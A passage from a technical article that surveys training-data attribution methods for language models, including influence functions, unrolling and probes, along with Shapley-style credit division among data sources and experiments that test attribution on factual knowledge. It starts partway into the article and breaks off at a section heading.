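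In tests on grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97, so EK-FAC's extra pass made little difference. The choice between two ways of saving memory mattered more. On 16 pairs of test sentences, rankings that used compressed question gradients, as Grosse and colleagues do, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings that used random projection. A publisher paid by rank could therefore gain or lose money depending on which of the two is used.

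### Following the training run

Another family of methods, known as unrolling, traces a document's push through the rest of training. Suppose the model sees document *z* at step *k*. By the end of training, the effect of leaving it out of that step is approximately

η*ₖ* × (product of (*I* − η*ₜHₜ*) over all later steps *t*) × ∇*L*(*z*),

where η is the learning rate, *I* is the identity matrix, and *Hₜ* is the curvature at step *t*. Each later step shrinks the push in the directions where the loss curves steeply. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, every step keeps 90% of the push, and after 50 steps only 0.5% is left. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% survives. The calculation takes account of when the model saw the document and does not require training to have reached a minimum, but a straightforward version has to store the model's parameters at every step.

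*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces this burden with a method called SOURCE (an acronym unrelated to data sources). The method divides training into a few segments, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, and estimates both from a few saved models. With one segment, the formula approximately reduces to an ordinary influence function, but with two or more it can estimate how a pretraining document affects the model after fine-tuning. A developer would need this to study a medical myth that the model learned in pretraining and that later training partly suppressed.

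*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by fixing every random choice in training, such as the order of the data, and differentiating backwards through the whole run. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom delete random subsets of the training data, retrain, and compare the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they deleted 1% of the data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

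To reach this accuracy, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computing for each question as the training run itself. For Olmo 3, at $2.75 million per training run, one question would cost $8 million to $14 million. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of documents, and training with standard recipes often doesn't. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but documents used before then receive no score. MAGIC builds on a technique that *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) demonstrated on models with up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones.

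Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can compute each document's influence on any weighted sum of behaviours. A developer who wants to know how each document affected the average margin over TruthfulQA's 817 questions therefore needs one pass instead of 817. Separate scores for each question are harder to compute. Chen and colleagues estimate them from a smaller number of well-chosen sums, and their methods outperform the available alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

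Methods that approximate unrolling usually assume that the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares the estimates from both versions with the actual effect of leaving a document out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. For a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error grows with the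 learning rate and the number of training steps left, so estimates are least reliable for documents seen early in a long run.

### Scoring documents without the Hessian

Several methods that need less compute skip the inverse Hessian. Activation similarity compares the network's activations at some layer for a document and for the model's answer. A linear probe can score training documents just as it scores a model's answers for honesty. Kowal and colleagues show how probes relate to influence functions, starting from a method they call Concept Influence.

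An ordinary influence function asks which documents made a particular answer more likely. The result can depend on incidental wording, such as a brand name in the answer. Concept Influence replaces the answer with an internal direction **v**, such as the one a probe uses. Let *a*(*x*) be the activations at the chosen layer when the model processes a test text *x*, and let *f*(*x*) = **v** · *a*(*x*) measure how strongly they point along that direction. The influence of document *z* is then

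∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

which differs from the earlier formula only in the factor on the left.

Two simplifications turn this into a probe-like score. The first is to replace *H* with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. The chain rule then splits each gradient into two parts, one describing how the parameters affect the activations and one describing how the activations affect the loss or the concept. For the concept, the second part is just **v**. Replacing the product of the parameter-related parts with the identity matrix as well leaves

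**v** · (gradient of *L*(*z*) with respect to the activations).

This measures whether training on the document shifts the activations along **v**. Kowal and colleagues approximate this shift by subtracting the activations for the model's own response to a prompt from those for the response in the training data, then taking the dot product with **v**. Earlier work had introduced this score, the "projection difference", without the derivation. The simpler "vector filter", **v** · *a*(*z*), omits the model's own response.

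Each simplification discards information. When it leaves out the model's own response, the vector filter gives a high score to a flattering training answer even if the model already flatters in the same way and has nothing to learn from it. More generally, probes measure how the model represents a document's content, not what would change if the document were missing. Any confusion in **v**, such as the mixing of honesty with obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found, also affects both probes and Concept Influence.

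A language model can also read every document and grade it against written instructions, for example by rating from 0 to 10 how misleading its medical claims are. Such a grader can recognise a true but misleading sentence, and its instructions are easy to revise. But it grades only the text, so all 500 pages that recommend antibiotics for influenza would get similar grades, including those that had no effect on the trained model. The grader may also share the misconceptions it is supposed to detect.

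Keyword search is older than any of these methods. BM25, the standard version, adds up a score for each word that a document shares with the question and its answer. It gives rare words more weight, adds less for each repetition of a word, and penalizes long documents. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it gives the same ranking for every model trained on the same data. It can also miss negation, because search programs normally discard very common words. "Antibiotics cure influenza" and "Antibiotics do not cure influenza" then become identical. Sindlinger and colleagues kept common words in their tests for this reason.

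Grades and keyword scores don't estimate a counterfactual effect, but they take less compute than influence functions and match or beat them in some experiments on facts and dispositions.

### What each method costs

The main difference in cost is between work that a developer does once for a training set and work that every new question requires.

| Method | Done once | Done for each new question or concept |
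|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | Index the words | Look up the words |
| Language-model grader | Nothing | Read every document |
| Activation similarity and probes | Compute activations for every document | One dot product per document |
| Gradient similarity | Compute and compress a gradient for every document | One dot product per document |
| TrackStar | The same, plus fitting a curvature correction | One dot product per document |
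| K-FAC and EK-FAC with full gradients | One or two passes to fit the curvature | Gradients for all candidate documents, shared by a batch of questions |
| SOURCE | Fit the curvature at several saved models | Gradients for all candidate documents at those models |
| MAGIC | Train the model reproducibly | Three to five times the computing of the training run |

Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on the same text once. Computing activations takes about a third of that, because it omits the backward calculation. Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds, and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, about the same as an ordinary influence function. The timings for Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function exclude the time needed to prepare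 the inverse Hessian. On the same hardware, scoring 365 million passages would take about eight months with the vector filter and more than 13 years with Concept Influence. Developers would spread the work over many processors, which would shorten both times but leave the ratio at about 20 to 1.

Preparing the inverse Hessian can take much longer than using it. In a test on a very small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports about 1.2 hours to fit EK-FAC and 3.6 seconds to compute the scores. The method therefore suits developers who ask many questions about one model. A payment system that had to score every new version of a model would have to repeat the preparation each time.

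### Objections and replies

The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training of large models usually stops earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula undefined or misleading. Researchers address this by replacing *H* with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and adding a small constant called damping to the curvature in every direction.

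In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between the repaired formula's estimate and the result of retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model; damping keeps the parameters close to their current values; and retraining may continue to a minimum that the original run never reached. The other two are ordinary errors, from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. For most of the networks they tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three parts.

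They therefore propose a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that would fit the document less well while staying close to the finished model's parameters and producing similar predictions on the training data. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the repaired formula as the exact influence for this target rather than an approximation to the original one.

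When training is unfinished, the new target can even be an improvement. Suppose the model in the four-report example stops at 7, before reaching 8. Retraining to the end without the 2 gives 10, a change of 3, but 1 of that comes from finishing the training. The new target leaves that part out.

Redefining what influence functions estimate is less helpful to a publisher who wants to show that a model would never have learned a fact without its articles, because the new target keeps the model's other predictions close to those of a model that did train on them. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They tested their estimates against the new target and left open how well it represents actual training.

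Unrolling is a more direct answer because it follows training as it happened. It also lends some support to the simpler influence function. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, unrolling approaches the influence function as training continues, even when the loss has many local minima. Training must settle at one of these minima with a gradually shrinking learning rate, and the influence function still misses movement along completely flat directions. In a small regression experiment, the two methods' predictions eventually had a correlation of about 90%. Large language models stop training well before the theorem's limit, so the theorem explains why influence functions might work for them but doesn't guarantee that they do.

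A second objection is that training is partly random, so even retraining gives a different answer each time. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that testing a single document by retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose chance shifts the probability of a false answer by about 2 percentage points from run to run, and one document shifts it by 0.01 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 320,000 runs with the document and as many without it. A low correlation between an estimate and the results from a few retrained models may therefore reflect noise in the retraining rather than a bad estimate.

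Researchers have proposed estimating a document's influence on the whole distribution of models that training could produce. Imagine that with a certain page in the training set, every run gives the false answer a probability of 50%, while without it half the runs give 0% and the other half 100%. The page doesn't change the average probability, but it removes the variation between runs. In one of their experiments, removing a data point barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the variation between runs.

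Ilyas and Engstrom take the opposite approach and fix all the random choices, which makes the effect on one particular model well defined. This suits an auditor investigating a harmful answer from a model already in use. A buyer deciding how much to pay publishers would probably want to average over several runs, which takes several times the computation, because it would be odd for a publisher's income to depend on how the documents were shuffled.

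The third objection is that scores for single documents miss the effects of groups such as the 500 influenza pages. In the example of the four reports, the estimated effect of removing each of the three 10s is −0.5, for a total of −1.5. Removing all three leaves only the 2, so the true change is −6. The formula assumes that each removal has the same effect whatever else is missing, but removing a 10 has a larger effect when the other 10s are already gone.

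MAGIC computes exact derivatives, but its predictions still get worse as Ilyas and Engstrom delete more of the data, up to 20%, because the model's true response is not linear. Their tests also delete documents at random, which is an easy case because most of any large group of similar documents remains. A random 1% of a training set would contain about five of the 500 influenza pages, and the model could learn the same claim from the other 495. Removing a publisher can delete most of the documents on a subject at once, and a high score on random deletions does not show that a method can predict the effect.

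## How credit is divided among sources

Even if a developer could retrain a model on every possible selection of sources, they would still need a rule for dividing the credit among them. Most of these rules come from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how to share what a group of players produces together. Here the players are the sources, and together they produce the trained model's score.

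### The utility function

The utility *U*(*S*) of a set of sources *S* is the score of a model trained on them. For truthfulness, this could be the average margin or the share of benchmark questions that the model answers truthfully. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed Data Shapley, the best-known valuation method of this kind. They stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data.

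### A reporter, a copier and a rumour

Suppose newspaper A reports a fact, website B copies A's report, and website C spreads a rumour about something else. Including A or B in a model's training data raises its truthfulness score by 6 points, and including both raises it no further. Including C lowers the score by 3 points. A model trained on all three sources therefore scores 3 points higher than a model trained on none of them.

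The leave-one-out value of a source is *U*(all sources) − *U*(all sources except this one), the change in score from including it. A and B supply the same fact, so removing only one of them doesn't change the score. The values are 0 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. They add up to −3, although the sources together raised the score by 3, and neither A nor B gets credit for a fact worth 6 points.

The Shapley value avoids this because it credits each source with the change in score when it joins, averaged over all orders of joining.

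| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | −3 |

With *n* sources, the same average can be written as a sum over every set *S* that does not contain source *i*:

value of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*) ].

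|*S*| is the number of sources in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those sources join before *i*.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total gain, here 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Symmetry means that two sources get the same value if they would add the same amount to every selection. The null-player condition gives zero to a source that never changes the score. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate scores, such as one per test question, a source's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

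Dropping the efficiency requirement gives a wider family of rules, called semivalues. Each rule also averages a source's contributions to different sets, but with its own weights.

| Rule | Weight on each set of *k* other sources | Value of A and of B | Value of each if a second website copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if *k* = *n* − 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 / (*n* × number of sets of size *k*) | 3 | 2 |
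| Banzhaf | 1 / 2^(*n* − 1) | 3 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each individual set the same weight. Medium-sized sets therefore carry the most total weight under Banzhaf, because there are more of them. With a second copier, the three Banzhaf values for the fact add up to only 4.5 of its 6 points.

### Copying and corroboration

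It seems odd that B, which did no reporting, gets as much credit as A. In *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) prove that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the copy gets exactly half the value. They consider this unfair, since a company that packages other people's data could claim half the proceeds just by duplicating it.

Their alternative drops symmetry and counts only the orders in which originals join before copies. A then gets 6 and B gets 0. If B had added a detail worth one more point, it would get 1. But someone has to decide from provenance records which source is the original, because the scores of trained models do not contain that information. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) extends the approach to data-related services and also needs an explicit account of which data came from which.

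One justification for the equal split is that A and B are interchangeable to the buyer. If A refused to license its archive, B could supply the fact alone and would be worth 6. The Shapley value rewards a source's usefulness to the model, regardless of the work that went into it. The equal split therefore doesn't suit a buyer who wants to support reporting, because half of the money for A's discovery goes to B. A source can also copy deliberately to raise its payment, which *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) tries to prevent with other semivalues.

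Now suppose that B sent its own reporter and confirmed the story. The model still scores 6 with either source or both, so the Shapley values are still 3 and 3. If a second article made the model more confident and raised the score to 8, A and B would get 4 each, but a copied article might have had the same effect. The formula uses only the scores of trained models, which can be identical whether B checked the fact or copied it.

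Confirmation is valuable to someone who does not yet know whether A's report is true, but a truthfulness test has an answer key, so that question is settled before the valuation begins. Independence can still earn credit when A is wrong. Suppose 10 of A's 100 reports contain errors. A copier repeats all 10, while an independent newspaper may get most of them right and improve the model's answers to those questions. B can therefore earn credit for correcting A, but gets no extra credit for having checked the other 90 reports.

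### Approximations for language models

Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset of the sources. Three sources have 8 subsets, including the empty one, and 22 sources have about 4.2 million. Ghorbani and Zou therefore draw random orders, add one source at a time, retrain, and record each change in score. Once the score is close to that of the full dataset, they stop and count the remaining changes in that order as zero. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders for sources of language-model data, which means at most 1,408 models for 22 sources. It also trains proxy models to reduce computation further, so the values describe the data's worth to the proxy rather than to the model the developer uses.

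Ghorbani and Zou applied their method to patient data from 22 British health centres. One centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the general population, but Nottingham's patients who developed the disease did not differ significantly in age from those who did not. The researchers suspect this explains the negative value. A source can therefore lower a model's score even if all its records are accurate, so a negative truthfulness value would not prove that a publisher had printed falsehoods.

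Most of the retraining can be avoided for one kind of fine-tuning on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, valued nine sources of such data. They prove that if training on each source in turn reaches its exact optimum, each source shifts the relative log-probabilities of two answers by an amount that does not depend on the other sources. Adding these shifts predicts the effect of any combination of sources, so nine training runs replace the 511 needed to train on every combination. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, but the predictions differed from the results of models trained on the combinations by at most twice the usual difference between repeated runs.

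In pretraining, even one run per source may be too expensive. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide the credit at each training step instead. They ask how much the loss on a test text would have fallen if only some of the documents in that step's batch had been used to update the model. For small steps, a document's Shapley value is approximately

Σ η*ₜ* ∇*L*(test text) · ∇*L*(document),

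where η*ₜ* is the learning rate and the sum covers every step that uses the document. This is the same quantity as an idealised version of TracIn. It took hardly longer to compute than ordinary training.

This approximation does not divide credit between copies, so if A and B appear in the same batch, each gets full credit for the same fact. A more accurate version, which roughly doubles the training time, includes the interactions between documents in a batch and reduces the credit for similar ones. If A and B appear in different batches, the first one probably gets most of the credit, because both gradients are likely to be small once the model has learned the fact. Shuffling the data determines which comes first, so B can get most of the credit even though it copied A.

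Each step of the method also starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so unlike retraining, the calculation leaves out how the rest of training would have gone without A. Wang and colleagues used the method on a small GPT-2 model and found that about 16% of the training texts had negative values. A new model trained without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. However, the utility was the loss on ordinary text, so these texts made prediction worse, whether or not they were false.

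The credit a source receives also depends on the training algorithm. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports values for the same data under stochastic gradient descent and under Adam, a close relative of AdamW, both calculated by repeated retraining. The correlation between them was only about 0.06. The paper's version of the one-run method for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured contributions and ran at about 95% of normal training speed.

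*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) instead scales influence functions to models with billions of parameters, in order to credit or pay data providers. Influence functions approximate leave-one-out values, so they should give A and B values of about zero in the example. Switching from an in-run method to influence functions could therefore change how a market treats copied facts, even if both estimates are accurate.

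### Changing the score

Suppose a fluency score rises by 2 if the training data include A, B or both, and by 4 if they include C, the rumour site, whose gossip is lively and well written. The Shapley values for fluency are 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. C is the most valuable source under this score, although it was the only harmful one under the truthfulness score.

A buyer who wants both qualities can combine the scores, with weight *w* on truthfulness and 1 − *w* on fluency. By linearity, A and B are each worth 1 + 2*w*, and C is worth 4 − 7*w*. C has positive value when *w* is below 4/7, and is worth more than A or B when *w* is below 1/3.

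Data values can disagree even when they are based on performance measures that are nearly the same. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Heymann and colleagues, 2025) compared data values based on accuracy with values based on the F1 score, another common measure of how well a program sorts cases into two classes. The rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was 0.95 on the Breast dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit. On the last two, data that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other.

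Banzhaf values were usually steadier, with correlations of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.87 on the same datasets. On Titanic, the measures agreed best about contributions to medium-sized sets, which get most of the weight in a Banzhaf value. On another dataset, Pol, the Banzhaf correlation was 0.40, lower than the Shapley correlation of 0.67.

### Arbitrary and gameable values

Some choices remain open even after everyone agrees on the task and the final model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, test how much three of these choices matter.

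Shapley values depend partly on how the analyst scores models trained on very little data. They require a score for every subset, including single documents, which are too little to train a useful model. The analyst can score whatever model results, or give every subset below a certain size the same score as no training. In the example, suppose the analyst considers one source too little to train on and gives each source alone a score of 0. All larger sets keep their scores. The Shapley values become 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. The finished model is unchanged, but C no longer has a negative value because it gets credit in the orders where it joins second and makes training possible.

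A source's share of the credit also depends on the scale chosen for the score. Suppose one source reduces a model's mean squared error from 100 to 25, and the next reduces it from 25 to 4. The first source accounts for 75 of the 96 points of improvement, or 78%. If the analyst takes square roots, the error falls from 10 to 5 to 2, and the first source's share is 63%. Both scales rank any set of models in the same order, so a developer choosing the best model has no reason to prefer either.

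The third choice is how heavily to penalise different errors. Diehl and Wilson score a classifier by its true-positive rate minus *p*/(1 − *p*) times its false-positive rate. They vary *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives the false-positive rate between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the true-positive rate. Scoring truthfulness involves the same choice, since Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of the same form for wrong answers.

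Diehl and Wilson ran these tests on three classification tasks and two regression tasks, all with small tabular datasets and simple models. Varying one choice at a time, they tried every cut-off for small subsets up to 10% of the dataset, both mean squared error and its square root for regression, and 100 values of *p* for classification. They then measured the gap between each data point's highest and lowest payout, with the average payout set to 1.

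For most data points, the payout depended heavily on how the utility treated small subsets. In the credit dataset, changing that treatment could raise the median person's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some people's by as much as 15 times the average. These are worst-case gaps for each person separately. No single utility could give everyone their best result, because the payouts always add up to the same total. Totals for random groups containing 10% of the data also shifted, so gains and losses within a group did not fully cancel out.

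Rankings also changed. Under a rule that discards the lowest-valued 10% of the data, 2% to 5% of data points were kept with some utilities and discarded with others. When the treatment of small subsets changed, Banzhaf values ranked the data much more consistently than Shapley values because they give those subsets less weight. Banzhaf values were about as unstable as Shapley values when the other two choices changed.

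Diehl and Wilson also find that whoever calculates the values can easily exploit this freedom. They call a set of utilities gameable if finding the one that most favours a chosen group takes little more work than calculating the values. With a short list of defensible utilities, the valuer calculates the values under each and keeps the most favourable. The treatment of small subsets offers far more combinations, 2¹⁰⁰ if there are two options for each of 100 subset sizes, but the valuer can choose the better option for each size separately and needs only 200 comparisons. For the penalty for errors, the group's total changes linearly with *p*/(1 − *p*), so the best choice is always at one end of the range and two calculations are enough.

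A developer that owned one of the newspapers in its training data could use these methods to raise that newspaper's share and defend every choice as reasonable. Diehl and Wilson did not test language models or whole publishers, so their figures do not show how much money would shift in a licensing market. The search methods do not depend on the type of model, although each evaluation would take far more computation with a language model.

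### What the axioms leave open

Any payment scheme needs a rule, and the case for Shapley values is that they follow from conditions contributors might accept before knowing their shares. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) present the Shapley value as the only scheme that combines several properties people want in a data value. Wang and colleagues argue that this uniqueness removes ambiguity about which attribution framework to use, and that influence functions have no comparable foundation. In a practical test, Ghorbani and Zou searched three datasets for mislabelled examples. Checking the examples with the lowest Shapley values first found the errors sooner than doing the same with leave-one-out values, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the datasets.

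Diehl and Wilson reply that the axioms apply only once someone has chosen a utility, and do not determine that choice. In the example, C's Shapley value is −3 for truthfulness, 4 for fluency and 0 for truthfulness with a minimum of two sources. All three values satisfy every axiom. Proposals to pay royalties by Shapley value therefore need agreement on the utility.

Ghorbani and Zou consider it desirable for values to depend on the task. This is a good argument for letting values vary with some choices, since a buyer who wants a truthful model should value C differently from one who wants a fluent model. It is a weaker argument for letting them vary with how small subsets are treated, because the buyer gets the same model either way and has no obvious reason to prefer one treatment.

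Leave-one-out values avoid part of the problem because they use only the full dataset and the sets with one source missing. The two-source minimum therefore leaves them at 0, 0 and −3. Changing the scale of the score can change their size but not their order. However, a market using them would still pay nothing for the fact found in both A and B.

This instability does not always occur. When Tamine and colleagues valued the nine sources of preference data with three reward models (models trained to rate answers), the results were broadly consistent. All three rate the general quality of answers, so their agreement does not show that publishers would rank the same on truthfulness as on fluency. It does suggest that a buyer can test for instability by repeating the valuation with several reasonable utilities, which is much easier when the model does not have to be retrained each time.

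A fair division of credit also may not show which data to buy. If a new source D supplies a different fact worth 2 points, its Shapley value is 2. A buyer who can afford only two sources and picks those with the highest Shapley values would choose A and B, which together score 6, although A and D would score 8. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) identifies a class of utilities for which choosing by Shapley value is optimal. Essentially, each source must add a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, though the total may then undergo a change of scale. Copied facts violate this condition.

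*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) proposes that valuers disclose the design choices behind their valuations. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough, because a valuer can select a utility to favour someone and still disclose it. They suggest that contributors agree on the utility, or that regulators limit which utilities a valuer may use.

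## Tests on factual statements

Facts are useful for testing attribution methods because researchers can usually find the training sentences that state them. They can then check whether a method ranks those sentences highly, and whether the model stops reproducing the fact when it is trained without them. The two checks often give different results.

### Deleting a fact and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues ran both checks on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To confirm where a model had learned a fact or grammatical pattern, they trained a second model without the sentences containing that fact or pattern and compared the two. They then tested whether influence scores computed on the first model ranked those sentences highest.

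The researchers drew their facts from a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Each had three phrasings and between 5 and 60 possible answers, and a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first under all three phrasings. Models rarely learn facts that barely appear in their training text, so the researchers kept only facts whose two entities occurred together there at least ten times. That left 601 facts for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 3,221 for a model trained on Wikipedia. For each fact that the model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because deleting every mention of France, for instance, would have changed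 the whole corpus.

The score was the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the relevant property. For one grammatical pattern, which allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", the best method scored 86%. For three other patterns, the best scores were between 30% and 51%. For facts, the best scores were 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

These figures are far better than chance, since each search covered five million other sentences. But the cases were favourable, because the researchers tested only facts that the second model had failed to learn. On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten named just one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. A few sentences expressed the right relation with the wrong answer, such as one about the capital of Germany.

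Some sentences scored as misses may have contributed to the model's answers. A sentence that mentions France makes "France" a more likely answer to many questions, and such sentences are much more common than those that also name Paris. The scoring rule was also stricter than the filter. A sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities, although the deleted text included many sentences that named only one.

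Keyword search did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The test ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a true and a false statement. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, which leaves a search for "France". Ranking by the true statement alone improved keyword search substantially.

The models were small and had the same architecture, and the researchers trained each one only once. Influence scores may identify more relevant text when used with larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues nevertheless warn that basing payment on such scores could lead to unfair compensation, and that sources could also get undeserved blame.

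### Facts that survive deletion

Deleting the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on the supported facts surprisingly little. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

These net changes combine larger losses and gains. On Common Corpus, the first model got roughly 113 of the 601 facts right. The second model failed on 52 of these but got roughly 30 others right that the first had missed. On Wikipedia, the first model got roughly 660 facts right, and the second lost 261 of these and gained roughly 160. The second model therefore retained 54% of the facts on Common Corpus and 60% on Wikipedia, even though its training text lacked every supporting sentence that the filter caught. Chance probably accounts for some of the losses and gains, since the two models also saw their training text in different orders.

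A model may still get a fact right after filtering because the filter missed some relevant text. An article about Warsaw might contain the sentence "It is the capital of Poland", which names only one of the entities. The model may also guess correctly. If it has learned that people with Polish names tend to come from Poland, it can get many birthplaces right without having been trained on text about those people.

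Larger models show the same pattern. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from saved early-training versions of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They replaced some documents in the next stretch of data and trained on that stretch again, five times for each condition. They targeted facts that the model had originally learned during that stretch. Replacing the documents that named both entities in a target fact, up to 4.7% of the data, lowered accuracy on these facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either entity of any target fact, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

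The models had already trained on earlier text, which could have taught them part of each fact. But *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for an English model that continued its training in Persian. A score for remaining exposure to the facts was 30.1% after the researchers removed Persian sentences that named both entities in a fact. It was 24.4% after they removed every sentence that named the fact's subject, close to the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy.

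Many facts don't depend on a small set of sources that a developer could remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) calls a fact in a Wikipedia article "unique" if a model retrained without the article gets it wrong, and "inferred" if the model still gets it right. A market that paid for data by its counterfactual effect would pay for the article's unique facts but not its inferred ones.

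### Keyword search and influence

In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on a much larger scale, using their TrackStar method on an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire training corpus. For 5,415 facts, they recorded whether any of the top ten passages supported the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages separately and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

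| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text similarity (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding text that supports a fact, but the text TrackStar found had a larger effect on the model's predictions. This larger effect remained when the search covered only Wikipedia sentences, with labels showing which sentences stated each fact. Training on the labelled sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. One possible reason is that the model had learned common facts early in training and had little to gain from reading them again.

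However, the extra training step is a weak test of whether a passage caused the model's answer. The step follows the passage's gradient, which TrackStar has already compared with the answer's gradient, so the test measures something close to what the score estimates. It also measures the effect of training on the passage once more at the end, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

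TrackStar's advantage did not appear in a smaller experiment. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* trained a GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences the model had generated. One training step on the ten passages that keyword search ranked highest changed a sentence's probability by 57% on average. TrackStar's passages changed it by 8.9%, and random passages by 8.8%. This version of TrackStar lacked the correction that it normally fits to the questions, and the test counted both increases and decreases in probability. Still, the result suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the model and the kind of text.

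*DATE-LM* used retraining, which is a better test. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 6,708 examples, including ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, keyword search ranked 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50. LESS, a method that compares gradients after adjusting them for the optimiser, ranked only 4% in its top 50. The researchers then deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. Although LESS had found far fewer supporting examples, its deletions left the model less accurate, with 29% of answers correct compared with 39% after keyword search's deletions.

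The two kinds of result may converge as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar selected were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained longer. The gap was still wide for their largest model, which is small by current standards.

### Invented facts and look-alike documents

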